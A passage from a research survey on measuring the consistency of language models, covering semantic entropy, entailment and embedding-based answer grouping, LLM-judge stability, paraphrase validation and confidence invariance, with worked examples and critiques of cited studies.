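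Questions designed for models do not automatically solve the problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote items about things models do, such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. The resulting scales were highly reliable, with an alpha of at least 0.93, but the 25 models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of the models' behaviour. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40, though even that figure is uncertain with so few models.

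*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) gives better evidence of stable differences between models, and it did not ask them to describe themselves. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how pleasant, moral or masculine each word seemed. The study separated the variation in ratings into what all the models shared, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's own pattern of ratings for particular words, and noise. These individual patterns made up 16.9% of the variation on average, and a model's pattern on one scale was easier to predict from its own patterns on the other scales than from those of other models.

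So models differ in ways that response bias cannot explain. It is less clear whether these differences amount to values. They were largest for associations with gender (34%) and smallest for pleasantness (4.8%), the scale closest to liking and disliking. The researchers used one prompt per scale, so they do not know whether the reactions would hold under different wording.

The forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues collected are harder to dismiss as response bias. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, which serves the same purpose as reversed items, so a habit of answering "A" could not have produced their rankings. Khan and colleagues' objection about the missing neutral option still applies, and a model may be giving the answers it has learned to associate with a good assistant.

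## Which test of sameness of meaning to use

Multiple-choice questions and rating scales produce letters and numbers, which researchers can compare directly. When a model answers in its own words, researchers need a test of whether two answers mean the same thing. The best-known method that uses such a test is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024. It is mostly used to detect answers that a model has made up, since these tend to change from one sample to the next.

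### Semantic entropy step by step

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, divide the method into three steps:

1. Sample several answers to one question, often ten.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches joins that group, and an answer that matches none starts a new group.
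3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

The test for a match is two-way entailment, which Kuhn and colleagues checked with an NLI model and Farquhar and colleagues by asking GPT-3.5.

In the original version, a group's share depends on how probable the model found its members:

$$p_g = \frac{\sum_{y \in g} P(y)}{\sum_{y} P(y)}$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability that the model gave to the exact text of answer $y$. Companies often don't reveal these probabilities, and researchers then use the share of answers in each group. This makes little difference. McCabe and colleagues computed both kinds of share for five models on four data sets, and on average they differed by at most about 5% of the total probability.

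The number of samples matters more. Ten answers can form at most ten groups, so their entropy can't exceed 3.32 bits, even if the model would give 50 different answers equally often, which would be 5.64 bits. To correct for this, McCabe and colleagues borrow a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If $n$ answers fall into $k$ groups, and $f_1$ of those groups have only one member, the estimated number of meanings is

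$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

For the six answers about Australia's capital, strict entailment gives four groups, three of which have one member, and the formula estimates eight meanings. Grouping by city gives three groups, two of which have one member, and an estimate of 4.5. The correction widens the gap between sameness tests because a paraphrase missed by the test becomes a group of one, which counts as evidence of further meanings. McCabe and colleagues' full method combines this formula with a second estimate. Using ten answers, it came closer to the entropy of 100 answers than the uncorrected method did for every model and data set, but it took the groups as given.

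Low semantic entropy means the sampled answers agree, whether or not they are right. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small model's answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result.

### Strict and weak entailment

The strict rule separates "Canberra" from "Canberra, in the ACT". Farquhar and colleagues also describe a weaker rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule puts the ACT answer in the Canberra group and lowers the entropy of the six answers from 1.79 to 1.25 bits, the same as grouping by city.

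The weak rule seems better suited to a question about a capital, where nobody asked about the territory. But it has a flaw that even a perfect judge of entailment could not repair. Consider three answers:

- A: "Canberra, founded in 1913"
- B: "Canberra"
- C: "Canberra, founded in 1927"

A entails B, and C entails B, so B matches both. A and C contradict each other, so they do not match. The weak rule is therefore not an equivalence relation, and the groups depend on the order of the answers.

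| Order | What happens | Groups | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B joins A; C does not match A and starts a new group | {A, B}, {C} | 0.92 |
| B, A, C | A joins B; C joins B | {A, B, C} | 0 |

In the second order, the method reports perfect consistency and puts two contradictory answers in the same group.

The strict rule avoids this problem in principle. Liu proves that "each is true exactly when the other is true" is an equivalence relation. In practice, an NLI model only approximates that relation, and it can classify A and B as equivalent, and B and C as equivalent, but not A and C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged that their groups can depend on the order in which answers are compared.

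One remedy is to put two answers in the same group whenever a chain of matches connects them. This gives the same groups whatever order the answers are compared in, but it always merges A with C. Another is to require every pair within a group to match, which keeps A and C apart but makes the choice of where to put B arbitrary. Liu links each matching pair of answers in a network and uses spectral clustering, a standard method for finding groups with many links inside them and few between them. The researcher must fix the number of groups beforehand or estimate it from the links.

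Anyone using the original procedure can at least shuffle the answers, group them again, and see whether the entropy changes.

### Keeping degrees of similarity

Some methods avoid the problem by never forming groups. Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a table $W$ of similarities between answers. If $D$ is the diagonal table holding the sum of each row of $W$, then

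$$L = D - W, \qquad K = \frac{e^{-tL}}{\mathrm{Tr}(e^{-tL})}$$

The exponential describes how heat would spread for a time $t$ through a network in which more similar answers have stronger links. Dividing by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) makes the eigenvalues of $K$ add up to 1. Because the eigenvalues are also all positive, they can replace the group shares in the entropy formula.

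The table below applies this to answers A, B and C. A match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, and $t = 0.3$, the value McCabe and colleagues used.

| Pairs that match | Score (bits) |
|---|---|
| All three | 1.44 |
| A with B, and B with C | 1.50 |
| A with B only | 1.54 |
| None | 1.58 |

The awkward case now gets the same score in every order, and that score lies between the scores for one group and for two. The scale is harder to interpret, since three answers that all match still score well above zero. The scores are useful mainly for ranking questions by how much their answers vary.

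A graded score of similarity in meaning is enough for detecting errors. McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 ways of flagging wrong answers from five models. Kernel language entropy and a graded count of meanings, calculated from entailment probabilities, were both in the top three. Ordinary semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. But a graded score doesn't sort answers into groups, so researchers can't use it alone to identify the model's most frequent answer or support a claim about what the model believes.

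### Similar sentences and equivalent answers

Graded methods also depend on the similarity scores they combine. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that researchers have worked hard on ways to combine these scores but have taken the scores themselves from tools built for other purposes. They tested those tools on four sets of answer pairs and later ran their own trained test on the same pairs.

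| Pairs of answers | Should they match? | Existing tool | Its average score | Trained test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence with the key fact replaced | No | Sentence embeddings | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Different facts with the same ending | No | The model's internal state | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answer | Yes | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | Yes | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

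Embeddings give "written by Charles Darwin" and "written by Alfred Wallace" a high similarity score because most of the sentence is the same. Suppose a method computes entropy directly from the eigenvalues of the similarity table, which for two answers with similarity $s$ are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$ after scaling. If two contradictory answers have a similarity of 0.91, the entropy is 0.26 bits. If a brief answer and a longer version of the same answer have a similarity of 0.29, it is 0.94 bits. The model that contradicted itself would look far more consistent than the one that gave the same answer twice.

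The score of 0.29 reflects both the strictness of the entailment rule and the NLI model's errors in applying it. Hoche and colleagues call the short and long answers equivalent because both contain the right fact. But in their example the longer one adds that Darwin published the book in 1859, so strict entailment should separate the two. A perfect NLI model would find that the long answer entails the short one but not the reverse, for an average of about 0.5. The 0.27 is a clearer failure, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing in reply to the question.

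### Training a test on right and wrong answers

To build a better test, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from Llama-3.1-8B, and a second model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. They then trained an embedding model on triples made up of two right answers, $a$ and $r$, and one wrong answer, $w$, to the same question. The embedding model reads the question along with each answer. Training minimises

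$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(a, w) - s(a, r) + 0.2\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two answers. A triple stops influencing the training once the two right answers are at least 0.2 more similar to each other than the right and wrong answers are.

Hoche and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance). They substituted the new test into seven existing methods, across 18 combinations of model and data set, and it improved 120 of the 126 results. The best variant reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

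The most informative comparison uses one embedding model before and after training, with the method of combining similarities unchanged. Training raised the model's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.76. The AUROC reached only 0.71 when the researchers used answers to unrelated questions as the wrong answers in training, so the encoder benefits from training on sentences that share a topic but state different facts. Removing the question from the input had a smaller effect, lowering the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.74.

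Hoche and colleagues conclude that the comparison, not the method of combining comparisons, limits these detectors. Their figures support a weaker claim, because changing either one improved detection. Replacing the comparison raised the mean AUROC by 0.07 to 0.12, depending on the method. Keeping the standard NLI comparison and moving from group entropy to a kernel method raised it by 0.07, from 0.61 to 0.68.

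The test conditions also put entailment at a disadvantage, because the models could answer at any length, whereas McCabe and colleagues followed earlier practice and asked for one brief sentence. On the WebQuestions set, semantic entropy with the NLI model was no better than chance (0.49), and the trained test raised it to 0.72. On a set of questions about images, the gain was only from 0.64 to 0.67. It is unclear how much of this advantage would remain if every answer were one short sentence.

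The trained test also needs a cut-off to group answers, which Hoche and colleagues fixed at 0.5 without tuning. In the table of answer pairs, sentences with a replaced fact average 0.45 and correct fragments average 0.57, so many pairs probably fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increased one method's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.75, nearly as large a gain as the method got from the new test.

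### Do all correct answers mean the same?

The training data treats any two right answers to a question as equivalent. That is reasonable for "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" but not for "Name a continent", where "Asia" and "Africa" are both right. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 questions with more than one right answer, including one that asks for a piece by Beethoven and has several hundred possible answers. A test trained this way on such questions would learn to treat different answers as the same.

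The assumption also hides differences in added details. If a judge checks only for Darwin's name, an answer that dates the book to 1859 and one that dates it to 1871 can both count as right, and training then makes them more similar.

Neither problem is likely to lower the AUROC much, because the AUROC measures only how well the uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones. Merging two right answers helps with that, since it lowers the uncertainty score for a question the model got right. The merger would matter to someone who wants to know whether a model keeps naming the same continent. So the results show that the trained test is better for detecting errors, but not that it is better at judging sameness of meaning.

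The encoder is never trained on two wrong answers as a matching pair, since they might be wrong in different ways, so it might learn to recognise truth instead of comparing facts. Hoche and colleagues argue that it does learn to compare facts, and they check this on one question. Two sentences naming Paris as the capital of France had a similarity of 0.975, and two naming Madrid had 0.980. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the sentences in each pair differ only in word order. The check also leaves out pairs of different wrong answers, such as Madrid and Rome, which the training never explicitly pushes apart. Treating those as the same answer would make a guessing model look confident. The encoder cannot have stored the answers to most new questions, so it probably does have to compare facts, and its good detection scores fit this.

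### How well automatic groups match human ones

A direct way to check an automatic test is to compare its groups of answers with a person's. McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer their questions that have many possible answers, and one annotator sorted the replies by meaning. The table covers the questions for which the annotator found more than one meaning. Its last column gives the normalised mutual information, which measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

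| Grouping method | Pairs on which it agrees with the annotator | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 0.72 |
| Two-way entailment, judged by an NLI model | 85% | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, linking answers at 0.95 similarity or more | 82% | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, 0.90 or more | 79% | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, 0.85 or more | 66% | 0.27 |

On these questions, entailment works at most slightly better than embeddings with a well-chosen cut-off. But the cut-off has to be very high, and only a narrow range is useful. This fits Hoche and colleagues' finding that contradictory sentences have an average similarity of 0.91, although the two teams used different embedding models.

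Even the best methods disagree with the annotator on about 15% of pairs. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell how many of those labels a second person would also have disputed. The questions also call for answers of one or a few words, which should be about the easiest case for any test of meaning.

### When answers run to several sentences

Entailment stops working as a test of sameness when each answer contains several recommendations. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise a president during a fictional naval crisis. They sampled 20 responses in each simulation, typically 50 to 120 tokens long.

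The first measure grouped the responses by strict entailment and took the share of pairs that fell into different groups, which is 1 minus pairwise agreement. Nearly every response formed its own group, so the scores were too high to distinguish one model from another. The weak rule gave the same result. It allows for added detail only when one text contains everything in the other, and most pairs here were neutral in both directions, meaning that neither text entailed or contradicted the other. For example, one plan might propose talks and a naval exercise, and another talks and a trade embargo.

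The NLI model is correct that the plans differ. But a measure on which every model is almost completely inconsistent reveals little, so Shrivastava and colleagues switched to 1 minus BERTScore, rescaled so that 0 means identical and 1 roughly means unrelated. To calibrate it, they had GPT-4o mini edit a set of answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, reordering the text gave 0.17, and changing the whole meaning while keeping the structure gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

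That threshold is doubtful for texts that a model writes separately. In one published example, GPT-4o twice recommends high-level talks along with reinforcements for the same naval task force, and the two answers differ mainly in the kind of reinforcement and the accompanying orders. The pair scores 0.47, above the average for texts whose meaning had changed completely. The edited texts kept most of their original wording, so their scores show how BERTScore responds to small edits, not how much two separately written descriptions of one plan would differ. The models recommended different things in several of the published examples, but the scores probably overstate how often this happens.

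The researchers also asked the models to rank 19 fixed options from most to least reasonable. GPT-4 was the least consistent model in free text but one of the most consistent when ranking. For long answers, it may be more useful to compare only the decision that matters, such as whether to withdraw the ships, although this doesn't show whether the rest of the plan is consistent.

### Whether an LLM judge gives steady verdicts

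An LLM judge is the most adaptable test because it can follow an instruction such as "ignore added dates". Two studies from 2026 measure how consistent such judges are when researchers reword or repeat the instruction. Neither study tested judges on whether two answers mean the same thing, so the results are only indirect evidence about that task.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge was given each item twice under one instruction, then twice under a reworded one. The drop in agreement due to rewording is the agreement between repeats minus the agreement between wordings.

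On average, rewording lowered judges' consistency by 18.1 percentage points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The drop was 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was accurate, 4.5 when they picked the better of two responses and 3.4 when they picked the more relevant of two passages. After the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the first two drops clearly exceeded 2 points, the level they considered practically important. Merging the coherence ratings into "high" and "low" reduced that drop to 7.4 points, as one would expect from a coarser label.

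The yes-or-no question about accuracy is the closest to asking whether two answers mean the same thing. On that question, rewording the judge's instruction changed the results by anywhere from about 1 point for the steadiest judges to 14 for Magistral Small. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so if sameness verdicts were equally sensitive, rewording the instruction would change two or three of them, and a single change can split a group of answers or merge two groups.

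Subtracting the judge's own noise can understate the effect of wording when the judge is inconsistent. Suppose a judge says "yes" 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other. It agrees with itself 52% of the time and across wordings 48% of the time, so the measured effect is only 4 points, although its usual answer has reversed. The measured effect is 100 points for a judge that always says "yes" under one wording and "no" under the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results from judges whose repeated answers agree less than 90% of the time.

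An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, since withdrawn, made two mistakes in deciding what counted as the same answer. One wording of the factual accuracy instruction reversed the meaning of the labels, so a judge that interpreted both wordings correctly had to give opposite labels. Comparing the raw labels counted this as inconsistency, which lowered every judge's score on that task. Researchers can avoid this by flipping the labels from the reversed wording before comparing them, as they do with reverse-worded questionnaire items. The other mistake raised scores. In the tasks with two candidates, the correct one always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked accurate and perfectly consistent.

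The new version uses forty pairs of instructions. The team checked that both instructions in a pair allow the same labels with the same meaning, but no independent reader has confirmed that the two instructions call for the same judgement.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how often model judges change their verdict when the same comparison is repeated. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The median was about 5% and the maximum was 56%, which can exceed half because ties were also allowed. Rewording the instruction changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Setting the models to choose their most probable output reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

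Yagubyan chose pairs of responses that were nearly equal in quality, which makes consistent verdicts harder. The order of the two responses also varied at random between trials, and GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever came first. The 13.6% therefore includes the effect of order and is probably too high as an estimate of random variation alone. A test of sameness should face fewer close calls when the answers are short facts, but it would face many with the plans in the crisis simulation.

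### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it leaves

Random errors can make a perfectly consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose ten answers all mean the same, and a judge misses each match 10% of the time at random. The other nine answers all join the first one's group with probability $0.9^9$, or 39%. In the remaining 61% of runs, the entropy is above zero. Averaging over many runs would not remove this error, because in this case the judge's mistakes can only raise the entropy.

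Combining verdicts before forming groups does help. If the judge examines each pair 11 times and the majority decides, the chance of a single group rises from 39% to 99.7%. In Yagubyan's data, 11 trials were also enough, on average, to recover the majority verdict of all 50 trials 95% of the time. Liu's network method achieves something similar without repeated trials, because a missing link between two answers has little effect on the groups if both answers match the same seven others.

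But repeating a judgment only reveals the judge's usual verdict, which can be very stable and still wrong. A judge that rejects a match whenever one answer is much longer will reject it 11 times out of 11, and a judge that treats any two sentences about Darwin as the same answer will do so every time. Repetition also won't remove the effect of an instruction that stays the same throughout.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. By the usual formula for the variance of an average, this would happen if the correlation between the judges' errors were about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as 2.3 independent ones.

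Errors can also be random but more common for some meanings than for others. Liu's analysis assumes that every true match has the same chance of a "same" verdict. Yu and Liu (2026) drop that assumption in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*. In their model, the judge labels two answers "same" with probability $q$ if their meanings differ, and with probability $q + \Delta w_c$ if they share meaning $c$. A larger $w_c$ means that the judge is more likely to detect a match with that meaning, perhaps because answers with that meaning are short.

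Suppose three meanings have sensitivities 1, 2 and 4 and make up 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the answers. An answer's expected surplus of "same" verdicts is proportional to its meaning's sensitivity times that meaning's share, which is 4/7 for all three. An answer with the common meaning, which the judge recognises poorly, is therefore expected to get as many matches as an answer with the rare meaning, which the judge recognises well. Even if we know the three sensitivities, we can't tell from the number of matches which answers have which meaning.

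Yu and Liu prove that this makes entropy harder to estimate when the judge is weak. As the number of answers, $n$, grows, the estimate can still approach the true entropy while $\Delta$ shrinks, provided $\Delta$ doesn't shrink too fast. With three meanings, $\Delta$ can shrink almost as fast as $n^{-3/4}$ if the judge recognises all of them equally well, but for nearly any uneven judge the limit is $n^{-5/8}$. For 10,000 answers, these expressions equal 0.001 and 0.003. The result holds even if the uneven judge recognises every meaning at least as well as the even one does.

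The theorem is about large samples and judges that barely beat chance, so it does not give the error to expect from ten answers and a good judge. But it shows that making a judge better at recognising only some kinds of answer can make the entropy harder to estimate.

To find shared or uneven errors, researchers need labels that don't come from the judge. They can have people label a sample of pairs from their own study, as Raj and colleagues did with 903 pairs. They can then compute the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers, for right and wrong ones, and for pairs that differ only in added detail.

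## When two questions are the same question

A set of paraphrases can test consistency only if all its prompts have the same meaning. If they don't, a model that detects the difference may well answer them differently, and the study will wrongly count those answers as inconsistent.

### Building and checking a paraphrase set

*Same Question, Different Answers* describes a fairly thorough procedure with five steps:

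1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each question. Its instructions include either a tip about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as casual, confident or inquisitive.
2. A program removes rewordings that are too close to the original. It divides the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and keeps only rewordings that score below 0.8.
3. GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as a judge, decides whether the two questions are interchangeable.
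4. An NLI model checks that each question entails the other, with a threshold of 0.75.
5. Five people judge a sample of the pairs.

"Seinfeld premiered on" shares two of its three words with "Seinfeld originally aired on", so it scores 0.67 and passes the second step. A ten-word question with one word changed scores 0.9 and fails. This limit on word overlap keeps near-copies from making a model look consistent, but it also favours rewordings that differ more from the original, which leaves more room for the meaning to change.

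Entailment normally holds between statements, and a question is neither true nor false. One workable reading is that one question entails another if every full answer to the first also answers the second. "Who wrote the book, and when?" entails "Who wrote the book?", but not the reverse. Checking both directions should therefore catch a paraphrase that adds or drops a condition. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) also defines sameness of questions as two-way entailment, and uses an LLM judge to check each direction. Running the judge on thousands of candidates would take too long, so some of the paper's methods first screen candidates by embedding similarity and check entailment last. Embedding similarity would be a poor final test because replacing one name or date barely changes an embedding,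 as Hoche and colleagues found with answers.

In the five-step procedure, the same model writes and judges the paraphrases, so it may miss the same change in meaning twice. The best safeguard is the human check, which covered about 1,250 pairs. Annotators agreed with the automatic steps on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500, 96.9% from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA. If all these pairs had passed the automatic steps, as the paper implies, between 2% and 8% of the accepted paraphrases differ in meaning from the original, depending on the dataset.

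### How a few bad paraphrases inflate inconsistency

An error rate of 4% sounds harmless, but errors accumulate over a set. If each of five paraphrases has a 4% chance of changing the question, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.96^5 \approx 0.18$$

A perfectly consistent model could then look inconsistent on up to 18% of questions. The damage depends on the measure.

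| What the study counts as inconsistency | What has to go wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Any differing answer in the set | At least one of five paraphrases is bad | 18% |
| Two paraphrases with differing answers | At least one of the two is bad | 8% |
| A changed majority answer | At least three of the five are bad | 0.06% |

These are upper limits, since a bad paraphrase may still have the same answer as the original.

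The GSM8K sets are larger, averaging 8.44 paraphrases, and have a higher error rate, at 7.6%. If the errors were spread at random, about half the sets would contain at least one. Yet GPT-4.1's answers received more than one correctness label in only about 15% of the sets. Either many of the paraphrases counted as errors left the answer unchanged, or the errors cluster in questions that are hard to reword.

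To test the effect of bad paraphrases, Faghih and colleagues kept only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. This stricter judging raised agreement with the annotators on GSM8K to about 97.7%. The table shows its effect on the mismatch rate, which is how often a question's original label differs from its most common label.

| Model | Judged by GPT-4.1-mini | Judged by GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 |
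|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

Faghih and colleagues' conclusion that stricter screening leaves their findings intact holds for the weaker models, whose high mismatch rates hardly changed. For the three strongest models in the table, the second judge cut small mismatch rates by roughly 30% to 50%, although for GPT-4.1 this is only about ten questions. A model that solves nearly every problem makes few mistakes of its own, so faulty paraphrases can account for much of its apparent inconsistency. The drop also suggests that faulty paraphrases cluster, because scattered ones would rarely change a majority.

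### Two screenings of the same questions

Questions about values are harder to screen, because no answer key shows whether a rewording changed the question. Moore and colleagues themselves reviewed all the English paraphrases in their data set, ValueConsistency. They removed 3 of 657 (0.5%) on controversial topics and none of the 396 on uncontroversial ones. In one of their example pairs, one question is whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the other is whether doing so is the government's responsibility.

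Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) reused some of these questions in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* to test whether models can stand in for survey respondents. Before seeing any model results, they listed the wording changes they would exclude, such as "everyone" in place of "citizens" or "necessary" in place of "should". Their script rejected 19 of the 108 pairs (18%). They took the pairs from the released data, so the rejected ones had apparently passed the earlier review.

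Moore and colleagues assume that two wordings ask the same question if an ordinary reader would take them to raise the same issue. By that standard, a model is inconsistent if it answers differently when the wording says "citizens" than when it says "everyone". Chidichimo and colleagues assume that a change in scope or strength makes a new question, because a careful person could answer the two differently. For example, someone may think that the state should provide health care for citizens but not for tourists, or that a reform is desirable but not necessary.

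The stricter standard is better for testing whether a model holds one precise view, since it does not penalise a model for answering differently when the questions really differ. A word list is a crude way to apply this standard, because "everyone" may mean "every citizen" in context, and a paraphrase can change the question without using any listed word. Chidichimo and colleagues say their script does not replace an independent human rating, and they also scored all 108 pairs as a check. Instead of discarding the rejected pairs, a researcher could move them to the comparison of related questions on one topic, where differing answers would suggest a less serious problem.

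Outside readers were much less likely than Moore and colleagues to accept that the rewordings asked the same question. For the German, Chinese and Japanese questions, the team recruited people fluent in English and the language concerned, and asked them whether all the wordings of a question asked the same thing. They said yes for 389 of 562 sets, or 69%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.5%, because it covers other languages and counts whole sets. With four rewordings per question, and assuming errors are independent, an error rate of about 9% per rewording would make 31% of sets fail. That 9% is still far above 0.5%, and close to the highest error rate in Faghih and colleagues' check. Some annotators may have answered carelessly, but the gap is a good reason not to leave this judgement to the people who built the data set.

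After the strict screening, people gave the same answer to both wordings about 85% of the time. Eight of nine recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did so every time, and Llama 4 Scout did so about 90% of the time. These scores are weak evidence that the models would be as consistent in separate conversations, because each model answered all five wordings of a question in a single reply and could repeat itself. A changed answer does not prove that two questions differ, because some people are undecided or inattentive. On a personality questionnaire in the same benchmark, people gave even an identical item the same rating only about 73% of the time.

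### When the choice of wording carries information

Even when two questions are logically equivalent, there may be good reason to answer them differently. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006) that a rational listener may respond differently to two equivalent descriptions, because a speaker's choice between them can reveal something relevant. "Half full" and "half empty" describe the same glass, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full, so hearing "half empty" is evidence that it was.

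Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let $w$ be the wording, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two possible background situations. Then

$$\frac{P(s_1 \mid w)}{P(s_2 \mid w)} = \frac{P(w \mid s_1)}{P(w \mid s_2)} \times \frac{P(s_1)}{P(s_2)}$$

Suppose speakers call a half-filled glass "half empty" 60% of the time when it was previously full and 30% of the time when it was previously empty. A listener who thought the two histories equally likely should, after hearing "half empty", consider the first twice as likely as the second. The wording carries no information about the glass's history only if speakers use it equally often in both situations.

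The wording of a question can carry information about the person asking. A patient who asks whether a drug is dangerous is probably more worried than one who asks whether it is safe, and a good doctor may spend longer on the risks. Some of Faghih and colleagues' paraphrases deliberately change the tone, and a confident question may suggest that the person asking already believes something. A model that answers two such versions at different lengths, or with different warnings, could be responding sensibly.

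But many rewordings that researchers test carry no such information. A listener can infer almost nothing from a speaker's choice between "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?", or from the order of the clauses in an arithmetic problem. Even when the wording is informative, it may not bear on the answer. In Sher and McKenzie's example, the speaker knows the glass's history and the listener does not. But someone who asks a model for the capital of Australia usually knows less about it than the model does, so the wording can reveal what the person wants or fears but gives little reason to change the answer from Canberra to Sydney.

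The objection is therefore weak against tests with a fixed correct answer, such as those behind the flip rates that Faghih and colleagues report. It is stronger for advice and contested questions, where the right response depends partly on who is asking. But a model that reverses its moral verdict to suit the speaker still lacks a stable value in the sense used here, even if its inference about the speaker is reasonable. Telling the model that a program chose the wording at random could help separate the explanations, because differences that come from reading meaning into the speaker's choice of words should then shrink.

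### Confidence over groups of questions and answers

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, build sameness into the definition of a model's confidence. They write $[x]$ for the group of all questions equivalent to $x$ and $[y]$ for the group of all answers equivalent to $y$. Confidence is then

$$c([x],[y]) = P(A_{[x]} = [y])$$

where $A_{[x]}$ is the correct answer group for the question, about which the model is uncertain. Because the definition refers only to groups, every wording of a question must have the same confidence for a given answer, and so must every wording of that answer. The confidences over all the answer groups also add up to 1.

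This describes what a coherent set of beliefs would look like, and a real model may not have one. Matta and colleagues therefore propose two invariance tests for any practical way of estimating confidence:

- Prompt invariance requires the estimate to stay the same when the question changes to an equivalent one. They tested this on 1,500 facts from Elazar and colleagues' collection, with two wordings each.
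- Generation invariance requires equivalent answers to the same question to receive the same estimate. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest estimates within each group of answers to 1,500 SimpleQA questions.

The main experiment estimated the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model in three ways. The first was to ask the model for the probability that its answer was right. The second was to compare the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" as verdicts on the answer. The third was to sample 16 answers and take the share that fell in the same group.

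The sampling method passes the generation test automatically, because every answer in a group receives the group's share. The other two methods sometimes gave one answer very high confidence and an equivalent answer very low confidence. On the prompt test, the sampling estimate moved by 0.163 on average between wordings, while the model's stated probability moved by only 0.025. The stated probability looks steadier because it was nearly always close to 1, whether or not the answer was right. It separated right from wrong answers little better than chance (an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.83 for sampling). An estimate that barely varies can pass an invariance test while carrying almost no information, just as a model can be consistent by always giving the same answer.

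Chance may explain much of the 0.163. If a model would give its main answer half the time under either wording, the share of answers matching it would still differ by 0.14 on average between two independent batches of 16. This chance difference would be smaller for questions the model is more certain about, so its average over all 1,500 facts is hard to predict without repeating the unchanged prompt. Matta and colleagues attribute the result to sampling each wording separately. Elsewhere they argue that such violations are not noise, because across six models their measure of semantic invariance worsened from 0.44 to 0.51 as the number of samples rose from 4 to 16. That would be good evidence if the measure is an average difference. But they call it a "spread", which may mean the gap between the highest and lowest values, and that gap tends to grow as samples are added.

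The prompt test also doesn't check that the model's most likely answer is the same under each wording. It compares only the model's confidence in its top answer under each, so a model that is 90% confident in Canberra under one wording and 90% confident in Sydney under another would get a perfect score. The definition requires comparing the confidence in one fixed answer, which would detect the change.

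The paper gives conflicting accounts of the effect of model size. It reports in its results section that smaller models are more sensitive to rewording, but states in its discussion that sensitivity grows with size among the Llama 3 models. It also assumes, as Hoche and colleagues did when training their test, that all correct answers to a question belong to one group.

### From rewordings to related facts

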